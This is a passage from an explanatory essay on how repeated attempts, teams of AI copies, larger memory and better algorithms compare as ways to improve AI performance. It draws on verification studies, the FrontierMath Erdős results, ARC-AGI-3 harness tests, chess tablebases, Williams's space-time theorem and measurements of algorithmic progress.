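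### Telling which attempt succeeded

A correct answer among 10,000 attempts is useful only if someone can identify it. Software tests and proof checkers can do this automatically, but many tasks have no such check. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) therefore separately models the chance that the attempts include a correct answer and the chance that a scoring program picks it.

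Brown and colleagues tried two ways to choose among answers to mathematics problems: a majority vote and a reward model, a second model that scores answers. When they raised the number of attempts by the smaller Llama model from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the share for which either method picked a correct answer rose, at best, from 40.5% to 41.4%. Votes level off because, when a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more votes only make the wrong answer more certain to win.

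An automatic check that sometimes accepts wrong answers also limits how much more attempts can help. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 10% of its attempts, and in another 5% writes a faulty one that passes the tests anyway. If it keeps trying until a program passes, that program will be correct two times out of three, however much computation the model uses. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) concluded from two sets of programming problems that no number of attempts would let a weak model match a sufficiently strong one. Once they counted the harm from accepting faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

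Stronger models don't remove the problem, because their wrong outputs pass a fixed check more often, according to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026). A strong model may make fewer mistakes, but they look more like correct work, so the check's error rate has to be measured again for each new model. In mathematics, a correct final answer can also hide faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a gap between automatic grading and grading by hand that persisted however many attempts the models made.

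With an unreliable scorer, more attempts can even make the final answer worse. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.3. Among a few answers, a correct one will tend to come first because correct answers score higher on average. Among very many, the winner will have an extreme score, and wrong answers produce more of those because their scores vary more. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

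n = e^(d² ÷ 2w²)

attempts, where d is the difference between the averages and w the difference between the standard deviations. In the example, n is about 260. If the standard deviation for wrong answers were 1.5, n would be only about 7.

Yano and colleagues found that scores from real reward models were consistent with their theory. They also proposed a way to stop in time without knowing which answers are correct, by fitting two bell curves to the scores and treating the one centered on higher scores as the correct answers' scores. This assumes that correct answers score higher on average.

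Researchers can raise these ceilings by building better checkers. The checker in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) uses the relations among all the candidate answers, and it chose among 64 answers up to 6% more accurately than other checkers. Running more copies of a checker may help less. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models checked the individual steps of solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Longer reasoning raised the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B from 60 to 71 out of 100, but sampling up to 16 quick checks and taking the best hardly helped. On tasks like this, the value of many copies may depend on how long and how well a single checker can reason.

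### Sixty-eight open problems

Unsolved mathematics problems are a good test of repetition because a computer can check a formal proof with very little risk of error. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularized and that were still open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected them, and an AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs.

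Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave the first results on September 1. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra brought its total to five:

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
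|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

All the attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Counting failed attempts, the first two solutions therefore cost about $10,000 each and the other three about $67,000 each.

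The three extra solutions seem to have come more from larger budgets per attempt than from more attempts. Every solution of problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so more attempts within the original limit might well have missed them. Astra had already disproved problem 1 in the benchmark run, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that solution out of the benchmark score because it had cost $405. Astra could spend more than intended because OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, and the testers used those of an earlier model, which turned out to be only about half as high.

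Repetition did matter for problems 548 and 571, which Astra solved only once in three attempts. But it solved problems 74 and 126 every time, and all 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures failed. If those failed attempts all had the same chance of success, we can be 95% confident that it was below 2%. Astra evidently had a good chance of solving a few conjectures and almost no chance of solving most, so extra attempts bring few new solutions. The evidence is limited, because the extra attempts didn't follow a fixed plan.

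By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Some of the problems Astra failed to solve were therefore solvable. Unless OpenAI reveals how many attempts it made and what they cost, we can't tell how much of the difference came from more attempts, longer ones or a better model.

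### Teams of agents

Unlike copies that work separately, a team can divide up a job and build on each other's results, but its members have to spend time communicating. In 1999, Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against a World Team in which more than 50,000 people took part at least once. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, another master advised it, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky thinks the team played far better than its best members would have played alone, but he sees the defeat as evidence that people combine their abilities poorly. A member who had analyzed a position in depth couldn't copy that understanding into a hundred other people's heads. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which makes the game much weaker evidence.

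AI teams have also had mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using models from three companies. OpenAI's models consistently gained from a central coordinator, Google's gained only slightly, and Anthropic's sometimes did worse in a team than alone. The benefit depended on how well a task could be divided, and was smaller when a single agent already did well. The successful teams cost more, so these results don't show that a team is the best way to spend a fixed budget.

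Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other grows faster than the team, from 28 pairs among 8 people to 120 among 16. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked for a similar effect in teams of AI agents that build applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and coordination took up more of the effort in larger teams. But the total number of tokens kept rising with team size. For example, eight agents that each use half as many tokens as a single agent would still use four times as many together.

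*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) works out when a fixed computation budget is better spent on a team of agents than on one. In a simplified version, an agent's error is proportional to 1/x^β when it gets x units of computation, and combining N agents divides the error by N^t. Suppose the budget is 16 units, β is 0.5 and t is 0.25. One agent with all 16 units has 1/4 of the error it would have with one unit, while 16 agents with one unit each have 1/2. If the two exponents are swapped, the team has the lower error. Messages between agents use up part of the budget, which makes a team less attractive.

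### Copies with the same goals and the same mistakes

Bostrom and Sotala expect copies of an AI system to avoid many of the problems of human teams. Raising a child in the United States takes decades and, by an estimate Sotala cites, costs more than $200,000, and the child has to learn every skill for itself. Copying a program takes very little time, and the only cost is the hardware to run the copy. Copying therefore remains profitable until another copy would earn less than its hardware costs. Copies can also share a skill that one of them has mastered, if the skill can be separated from the rest of the program.

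Copies may also agree on what they want. Large groups of people struggle to achieve even goals they all share, because each person can benefit from the result and leave the work to others. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom argues that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid such problems. Sotala adds that the clan's members might accept being deleted if that helped the rest.

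Copies of a program don't necessarily share a goal. If a program's goal is to get money for itself, each copy's goal will be to get the money for itself, not for the other copies. Sotala acknowledges that uploads might cooperate no better than people do. Even copies with a common goal would need time and effort to communicate, as the World Team did, though its members presumably all wanted to beat Kasparov.

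Identical copies may also make identical mistakes. Suppose several agents estimate a quantity, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.2. The average of 10 estimates has 28% of the variance of a single estimate, and the average of 100 has about 21%. Adding more agents can't bring it below 20%. This is one reason *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* favors fewer, stronger agents when errors are correlated.

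The same problem affects checking. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that adding AI judges can raise the chance of accepting a wrong answer if the judges share the same blind spots. If each judge has a 60% chance of being fooled by a certain answer, a majority of three judges accepts it 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven accepts it 75% of the time.

Copies of a model don't always think alike, though. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also used three. Its two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. A company could get more variety by giving copies different instructions or by using several different models, but it would lose some of the ease of communication that Bostrom and Sotala expect.

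### More researchers

Human science is the largest example of many minds working in parallel. In a common formula from growth economics, the rate of discovery is proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power. The power is below 1 if researchers often duplicate each other's work. With a power of 0.5, for instance, a hundred times as many researchers make discoveries only ten times as fast. Economists also allow that ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

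Yudkowsky believes that adding more scientists has brought extremely poor returns. In his judgment, science changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite the vast increase in the number of scientists. He offers this as an impression and admits that he knows most fields only from a great distance.

Yudkowsky considers several explanations, with different implications for AI. If problems have become harder, or if each discovery has to wait for the last, a million AI researchers would face the same obstacles as people. But some of the obstacles may come from human psychology. The physicist Max Planck claimed that new scientific truths are accepted only when their opponents die, and AI systems might not be so stubborn. Yudkowsky also wonders why a company of ten people often seems about as innovative as one of ten thousand. He suggests that only a few people in an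 organization can feel important, and that the rest stop trying to be important. If so, AI copies without such feelings might benefit much more from working in large numbers than people do.

### Several ways to spend one budget

Epoch AI suggests measuring how the number of solved problems grows with the budget per attempt and with the number of attempts. A company could extend this test to cover most of the disagreements about processors and copies. It could take a few hundred unsolved problems with a reliable automatic check and spend $3,000 on each problem in each of these ways:

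- one long attempt by a single agent;
- one attempt by a larger and more expensive model;
- ten separate attempts by copies of the same model;
- ten separate attempts by different models of similar ability;
- one attempt by a team of ten copies that share their notes.

If the team solved more problems than the ten separate copies, the benefits of communication would outweigh its overhead. If the different models did better than the copies, shared mistakes would seriously limit how much copying helps. If the single agent or the larger model beat all the groups, the company would do better to concentrate its hardware than to divide it.

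The company could then hide the automatic check's results and have AI judges choose among the ten copies' answers. Counting the correct answers the judges missed would show how much of the gain from copying would remain on tasks without an automatic check. Repeating the whole test with $30,000 per problem would show whether the best way to spend the money changes as the budget grows.

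## What more memory adds

The AI company in that test could spend its money on memory instead of processors. Extra memory can improve a system's performance in three ways: the system can reuse stored results instead of recomputing them, consider more of a problem at once, and keep what it has learned for later. The gain depends on both how much the memory holds and what the system stores in it.

### A tour of twenty cities

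A salesman wants the shortest tour that starts at home, visits 19 other cities and returns. The simplest program checks each possible tour in turn and keeps the shortest. There are 19 choices for the first stop, 18 for the second and so on, which makes about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ tours. A computer that checked a billion tours per second would take almost four years. It would need hardly any memory, just enough for the map, the current tour and the best tour so far.

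In 1962, Richard Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that stores partial results. Suppose the salesman visits ten particular cities and then arrives at an eleventh. He could have visited the ten in 3.6 million orders, but the best way to finish the tour is the same for all of them. The program stores only the shortest route for each combination of cities visited and last stop. It uses the routes through smaller groups of cities to build the routes through larger ones. For n cities, this takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps and n × 2ⁿ stored results. For 20 cities, that is about 4 × 10⁸ steps, which take under half a second at a billion steps per second, and 2 × 10⁷ results, which take less than 200 megabytes at 8 bytes each.

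Finding the shortest tour takes about 56 bits of optimization, measured against a random tour. A program that spent the same 4 × 10⁸ steps trying random tours would typically achieve about 29 bits. The extra 27 bits come from the memory and the algorithm together, because more memory would not help a program that only lists tours.

The method soon runs out of memory. Working out a tour of 40 cities would take about 20 days at the same speed, which is bearable, but the stored results would fill about 350 terabytes. Each additional city slightly more than doubles the storage needed, so doubling the memory isn't quite enough to add one city.

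### Chess endings in a table

Chess programs also store results, because different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. For endings, they can use tables computed in advance. The program that builds a table starts from every possible checkmate and works backward until it has the correct result for every position with a given number of pieces. According to revoof, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, the tables for seven pieces took five months to compute. They cover about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions and fill 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit per position.

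Looking up a chess position in a table can replace a lot of analysis. In one seven-piece ending, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture. Lichess' *Op1* gives an eight-piece example from the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Analysts needed about thirty years to establish that only one move would have saved the game, and a table now gives the answer immediately.

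Each extra piece multiplies the size of the tables by more than 100, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. Lichess doesn't expect a complete eight-piece set any time soon, but it offers a partial one for positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until something is captured, so whoever builds the table can ignore most other eight-piece endings. The partial set fills about 69 terabytes and covers only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, but these include about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

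Even perfect tables may add little to a strong program. The tables for up to six pieces fill 149 gigabytes. Jouni (2020), in *Stockfish github has nice syzygy test*, reports that they added about 10 to 20 Elo points to an older version of the engine Stockfish. The Chessprogramming wiki puts the gain for Stockfish 15 at 2.7 points. In *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, Uski reports that Stockfish 17.1 gained about 1.3 points over 50,000 fast games, which is within the margin of error. The tables are as accurate as before, so presumably the engine now plays these endings almost perfectly without them, and stored answers help most when a system can't find them in time by itself.

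### Williams's theorem

The salesman's program uses memory to save time. A computer can also do the opposite, and Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that the possible saving in memory is far larger than most experts had believed. His theorem concerns multitape Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on several tapes and move along them one cell at a time. If such a machine can do a computation in t steps, another can do it with memory proportional to

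√(t × log t)

John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant set the previous record, t ÷ log t, in 1975. For a computation of a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the old result gives about 25 billion memory cells and the new one about 6 million.

The proof cuts the computation into blocks of b steps. The machine can't move more than b cells along a tape during a block, so the result of a block depends only on a few stretches of tape, each about b cells long, written by earlier blocks. To find the result of the last block, the new machine needs the results of the blocks it depends on, which need the results of the blocks they depend on, and so on, through as many as t ÷ b levels. The obvious method stores b cells at every level, which adds up to t cells and saves no memory.

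James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a way to use the same b cells at every level, by adding new values to the old contents and subtracting them later. Full memory can still be useful. For example, a program can swap the numbers in two cells without using a third. If the cells hold 5 and 3, it adds the second number to the first, which gives 8 and 3. It then replaces the second number with the difference, which gives 8 and 5, and does the same with the first, which gives 3 and 5. According to Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025), an earlier proof that nobody could improve much on the 1975 result had assumed that two pieces of data can't occupy the same place at once.

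With this trick, the machine needs b cells for the shared values and only about log b cells of notes for each level, so the total is roughly

b + (t ÷ b) × log b

Increasing the block size b makes the first part larger and the second smaller. The two are about equal when b is √(t × log t), which gives Williams's result.

Williams's method saves memory but takes more time. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) gives a running time for the method that grows like 2 to the power of √(t × log t). Again ignoring constant factors, a computation of 10,000 steps would fit into about 365 cells, but the upper limit on its running time would be a 110-digit number of steps. According to Quanta Magazine, practical uses are unlikely.

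The theorem also doesn't cover every program on an ordinary computer, which can jump straight to any place in its memory. It does cover programs whose jumps follow a pattern the computer can work out in advance. *You Need Much Less Memory than Time*, in Communications of the ACM, lists the general case as an open problem. Henzinger and colleagues have since described an OpenAI manuscript that reports a weaker saving for ordinary computers, with memory that grows roughly like t^(4/5). For a trillion steps, that would be about 4 billion cells, ignoring further factors.

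Williams says that memory differs from time because you can reuse space but not time. His theorem implies that some problems that fit into s cells of memory take nearly s² steps, so a problem that fits into a million cells may need almost a trillion steps. In this sense, a little memory can do as much as a lot of time, provided the machine with little memory has no time limit. An AI system usually has a deadline. For such a system, the theorem means that a shortage of memory rarely makes a problem impossible but can make solving it hopelessly slow. The practical reason to buy more memory is therefore that it saves time.

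### Four chunks

Some problems are hard to solve piece by piece because the pieces matter only in combination. For example, a lamp might light only when an odd number of five switches are up. A person who can see just four of the switches can't predict the lamp better than chance. Once people know the rule, they need hardly any memory, because they can check the switches one at a time and remember only whether the count so far is odd or even. But to discover the rule, they have to compare settings of all five switches. Holding more in mind at once therefore helps most when nobody yet knows how to divide the problem into steps.

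Working memory is the information people can keep in mind and use at the same time. In 2001, the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated its capacity at about four chunks, and Bostrom gives a limit of four or five. A chunk is anything familiar enough to remember as a unit. For most Americans, the nine letters FBICIAIRS form three chunks, the government agencies FBI, CIA and IRS. An expert can fit much more into four chunks than a beginner can.

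People with larger working memories tend to reason better. In 2005, Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway examined 14 data sets covering more than 3,100 young adults and found a median correlation of 0.72 between working memory and reasoning. Another analysis that year found a correlation nearer 0.5 between working memory and general intelligence. Differences in working memory would then account for about half of the variation in reasoning, or about a quarter of the variation in general intelligence. Neither correlation shows that a larger working memory causes better reasoning, because better control of attention could improve both.

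If training enlarged working memory, it would be a good way to test whether more memory improves reasoning. Thomas Redick and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned young adults to 20 sessions of either working-memory or visual search exercises, or to no training. The working-memory group became much better at the exercises but no better at reasoning. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 87 publications and also found no convincing gain in reasoning over groups that had practiced something else.

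This is strong evidence that people can't make themselves cleverer with memory exercises. It is weaker evidence about the value of a larger working memory, because Redick's participants didn't improve on other tests of working memory either. They may have learned the exercise and still been able to hold only four chunks in mind. Engineers can enlarge an AI system's memory directly, so AI systems are better subjects for testing what more memory adds.

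Bostrom warns, in a passage that AI Impacts reprints, that comparing human working memory directly with a computer's memory would be misleading. A cheap laptop can store millions of words without relating any two of them, whereas a person can think about the four chunks in working memory together, which takes processing as well as storage. Going from four items to nine raises the number of pairs a mind could compare from 6 to 36, and the number of possible orders it could consider from 24 to 362,880.

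Bostrom expects digital minds to have larger working memories, and thinks they might grasp at a glance complex relationships that people can only work through by "plodding calculation". People already extend their working memory with paper, but they read and write slowly and can think about only a small part of the page at a time.

### Where a language model keeps things

A language model can draw on three kinds of memory, which differ in when the system fills them and how it uses them:

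| | Parameters | Context window | Outside store |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the system adds to it | During training | With every token it reads or writes | When it saves a note or a file |
| How long the contents last | Until someone trains the model again | Until the session ends or the harness drops them | Until someone deletes them |
| How the model uses them | Directly, for any task | Directly, by relating parts of the text to one another | Only after copying them into the context window |

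(A harness is the software that passes a task to the model and carries out what the model decides to do.)

Counting bits is another misleading way to compare models with brains, because we don't know how many bits either uses to store each thing it has learned. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, while a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 128 billion. We also can't easily measure the value of a model's memory by comparing large models with small ones, because in most models extra parameters add computation for every token.

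The context window is closer to working memory, and it has a similar drawback. In a standard transformer, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long requires about four times as many comparisons.

A model may also be unable to use everything in its window. In 2025, Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested models that could take in at least 128,000 tokens. Their test, NoLiMa, hides one sentence in a long text, such as a statement that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House. The model must then identify which character has been to Dresden. It can't find the sentence by matching words and has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99.3% of questions correctly when the text was short, but only 69.7% when it was 32,000 tokens long. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems,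 but they show that a model's advertised window can be much larger than the amount of text it uses well.

### Remembering how a game works

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a good test of memory because the player isn't told the rules and has to work them out and remember them from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on them. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

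OpenAI changed both settings. Its own harness kept the reasoning and, when the record became too long, replaced the older material with a summary, a method called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the number of tokens it wrote fell to about a sixth. (OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.) OpenAI's limit was 175,000 tokens instead of characters, but the window was about the same size because almost all the text consisted of game grids, in which each character is one token. The improvement therefore came from what the harness kept rather than from a larger window.

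OpenAI was testing its own model and recommending its own product. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later found a similar pattern with a newer model. ARC Prize ran Astra on two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. Astra's notes were very compact, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the hidden reasoning and compacts long records. Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize also varied how much the model reasoned before it moved:

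| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points on the Standard harness but made little difference on the Provider Adapter. Much of the extra thinking on the Standard harness probably went into recovering what the model had already worked out. The token counts and run times fit this explanation. When the model solved a game on both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens on the Provider Adapter. Runs on the Provider Adapter were also about 3.7 times as fast overall.

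Since the test counts actions, the higher scores also mean that Astra learned the games from less experience. By Chollet's definition, the system became more intelligent, although the model was the same.

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% is still a poor measure of what memory adds. The two scores come from different effort levels, and at the same level the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points. The harnesses also differ in at least two ways, and ARC Prize didn't test those differences separately. At the lowest effort setting, the model should have little or no hidden reasoning to keep, so compaction or some other difference must account for much of the 61.5-point gap there. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so Astra may do worse in the Standard harness partly because that setup is unfamiliar. A model trained to rely on its own notes might lose far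 fewer points.

The 99.9% is also unsuitable for comparing Astra with other models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes reports, including TNW's own, that compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still eight times Sol's score. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't regard success at them as proof of general intelligence. In a job where the rules change, old notes could mislead a model as well as help it.

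### Lessons that outlast the task

An outside store can hold programs as well as facts about the current position. ARC Prize also tried Astra on a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze-like game with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way. It then added others for combat, for predicting the patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened. Each program preserved something Astra had learned in a form it could reuse without further thought. ARC Prize credits these results to the model and its tools together, since the people who set the human baseline had no scratch pad or programming tools.

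Other copies of the model could use the same programs. Bostrom imagines a billion copies sharing their memories, but notes that this works only if they store what they know in a standard format. Copies of one program do this automatically, but unrelated AI systems might not, and the first uploads of human brains would not. Sotala describes an extreme version in which a population of minds takes nearly all its skills from a few shared modules and each mind learns only a few things itself.

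AI companies already pool what copies of a model learn during training. Many copies work on different batches of text, and the training program combines the adjustments to their parameters. Once the model is in use, its parameters normally stay fixed, so copies have to share what they learn as text or files, and there is soon too much to read. If 1,000 copies each wrote a 200-token note every hour, they would produce 200,000 tokens an hour, more than the window in OpenAI's test could hold. A billion copies would produce 200 billion. The copies would need a good way to search or summarize the notes, and most of what each one learned would never reach the others' context windows.

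Sharing also adds little if the copies all learn the same thing, and it spreads mistakes. Suppose each copy writes one note an hour, and one note in 100 is wrong. A copy that relies only on its own note has a 1% chance of being misled each hour. If 1,000 copies pool their notes, about ten wrong ones enter the common store every hour, and any copy may read them. Somebody has to check the notes, which is easy when a note contains a program for solving a maze and much harder when it contains advice on negotiating with a customer.

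### Testing memory by itself

ARC Prize could find out what produced Astra's gain by running four versions of one harness, one for each combination of keeping or discarding the hidden reasoning and summarizing or dropping old material. Some runs should also receive a memory of the same length from a different game. If the unrelated memory helped too, the gain would come from something other than what the model remembered. Repeating the test with a model that had learned to work from its own notes would show how much of the gap was due to unfamiliar conditions.

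A company could measure the value of a larger context window by testing one model with windows of 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens on tasks whose important details lie far apart. It would give the runs with smaller windows extra computation, so that all the runs cost the same. If the smaller windows then did as well as the largest, memory would mainly be a way to save time. If they didn't, a larger window would add something that more thinking can't easily replace, at least within the time allowed for the task.

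Testing whether lessons from one job help with later ones would take longer, such as 100 related jobs over several months. One group of copies would start each job with no notes. In a second group, each copy would keep its own notes, and in a third, the copies would share them. If the groups with notes increased their lead with every job, stored experience would be a source of lasting growth. If their lead stopped growing after the first few jobs, the notes would mostly save the copies from relearning the basics.

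## How better algorithms compare with more hardware

A better method can improve results as much as a far larger computer. In the antenna example, a little knowledge helped as much as a computer 1,024 times as powerful would have. Researchers who have made similar comparisons for real programs disagree about whether better algorithms or more hardware has contributed more to progress.

### Cheap computation or better thinking

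Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn from rewards, makes the best-known case for computation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have beaten all others "by a large margin". He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Most researchers work as if they will always have today's computers, which makes building in human knowledge the obvious way to improve a program. But soon after a typical project ends, computers are far more powerful, and a simpler program that can use the extra power overtakes the one the researchers built.

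Sutton uses chess as an example. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov with deep search and special hardware. Algorithms still matter in Sutton's account, since search is one, but his lesson is that researchers should choose algorithms that improve with more computation.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom put more weight on the quality of thought. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to contribute more to an intelligence explosion than faster chips. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes a mind that is only faster than ours, or a very large group of minds, from one that is no faster but thinks much better. He points out that other animals can't plan far ahead or reason abstractly, and that the speed and number of their brains don't fully explain this. He concludes that the better mind could solve problems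 that are practically out of reach for the faster mind or the large group, unless they first build such a mind.

This claim is hard to test on minds, but we can test a narrower version on programs by running old programs on new computers and new programs on old computers.

### Where the factor of 43 million comes from

Sotala cites a planning problem that became 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. Faster processors supplied a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. The figures come from a report by the US president's science advisers, which brianpeiris quotes in *Algorithms Rule Performance*. The report credits them to the mathematician Martin Grötschel, who said the problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003.

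Nobody waited 82 years. The numbers match a test that Bixby (2017) describes in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. The task was to find the best production plan given 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Bixby ran three versions of the same commercial program, CPLEX, on one Pentium 4 computer:

| Version | Time to solve | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 29.8 days | 1 |
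| 1997 | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| 2003 | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

If a computer from 1988 was 1,000 times slower, the oldest version would have needed 29,800 days, or about 82 years. The factor of 43,000 is therefore a measurement, but the factor of 1,000 seems to be an estimate multiplied in afterwards. All the versions searched for the same best plan, so the newer ones were faster but did not produce a better plan.

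The example is also a single problem. Bixby gives broader figures for mixed-integer problems, where some quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers. On a library of 1,852 real problems, CPLEX became almost 30,000 times faster between 1991 and 2007. Including later gains by a rival program, Gurobi, he estimates that algorithms have improved speed by a factor of 1.3 million since 1991, or 1.8 times a year. He calculates that 2017 methods on a 1991 computer would be about 300 times as fast as 1991 methods on a 2017 computer, which implies that hardware contributed a factor of about 4,000. Bixby helped found the companies behind both programs, so he has an interest in reporting large gains, but other researchers have also found large gains from algorithms.

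These gains came unevenly. One of the jumps that Bixby marks came in 1998, when programmers finally used a backlog of published mathematics, some of it from the 1950s. For purely linear problems like the production plan, he reports little progress after 2004.

### Old programs on new computers

A complete comparison needs all four combinations of old and new. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran them on programs that look for values that make a logical formula true. Six programs had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number that the best program in each group solved:

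| | Programs from 1996–2003 | Programs from 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer from 1999 | 73 | 106 |
| Computer from 2019 | 93 | 195 |

The new computer alone added 20 problems and the new programs alone added 33, but together they added 122. Part of this surplus comes from the time limit. A problem that would take an old program 1,500 minutes on the old computer still takes 150 after a tenfold speed-up from either source, which is far too slow, but both together cut it to 15, which just meets the limit. The surplus therefore doesn't prove that new programs make better use of new computers. Still, neither source alone would have come close to the present level. The oldest program, Grasp, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one. The test may understate the value of modern hardware, because Fichte and colleagues left out programs that use many processors at once, which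 the old computer couldn't run properly.

New chess programs play very well on old computers. *Measuring hardware overhang* used tests of a slowed-down Stockfish 8 to estimate that the program would still be rated about 3,000 on a home computer from 1997, and would match Kasparov on one from 1994. Deep Blue had needed 480 special-purpose chips to beat him.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize of up to $10,000 for a good experiment on that question. The follow-up, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, first matched an old program, Rebel 6, against a modern Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the match could not show how much worse it was. The next match was between versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computation to draw level, while affordable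 processors had become about eight times as fast. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three, which makes hardware's share of the progress three-eighths on this scale. Measured in rating points, its share was 30% to 50%, depending on the rating list. All the games were very fast, and the split may differ with longer thinking times.

Other comparisons attribute more of the improvement to hardware. According to *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), computing power accounts for 49% to 94% of past improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Katja Grace's 2013 survey, summarized in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that algorithms had typically contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware. Grace considered even that range optimistic, because people tend to measure progress on problems where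 it is fast.

The share of progress credited to better algorithms can also depend on the level of performance that researchers choose as a target, so a percentage means little unless the target is stated. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains this with image recognition, where the computation needed to match AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. If the target is easy, an old method can reach it with a bit more hardware, so the new method looks only slightly better. If the target is so hard that the old method could hardly reach it with any amount of hardware, the new method gets almost all the credit.

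### Why estimates for language models range from 3 to 60

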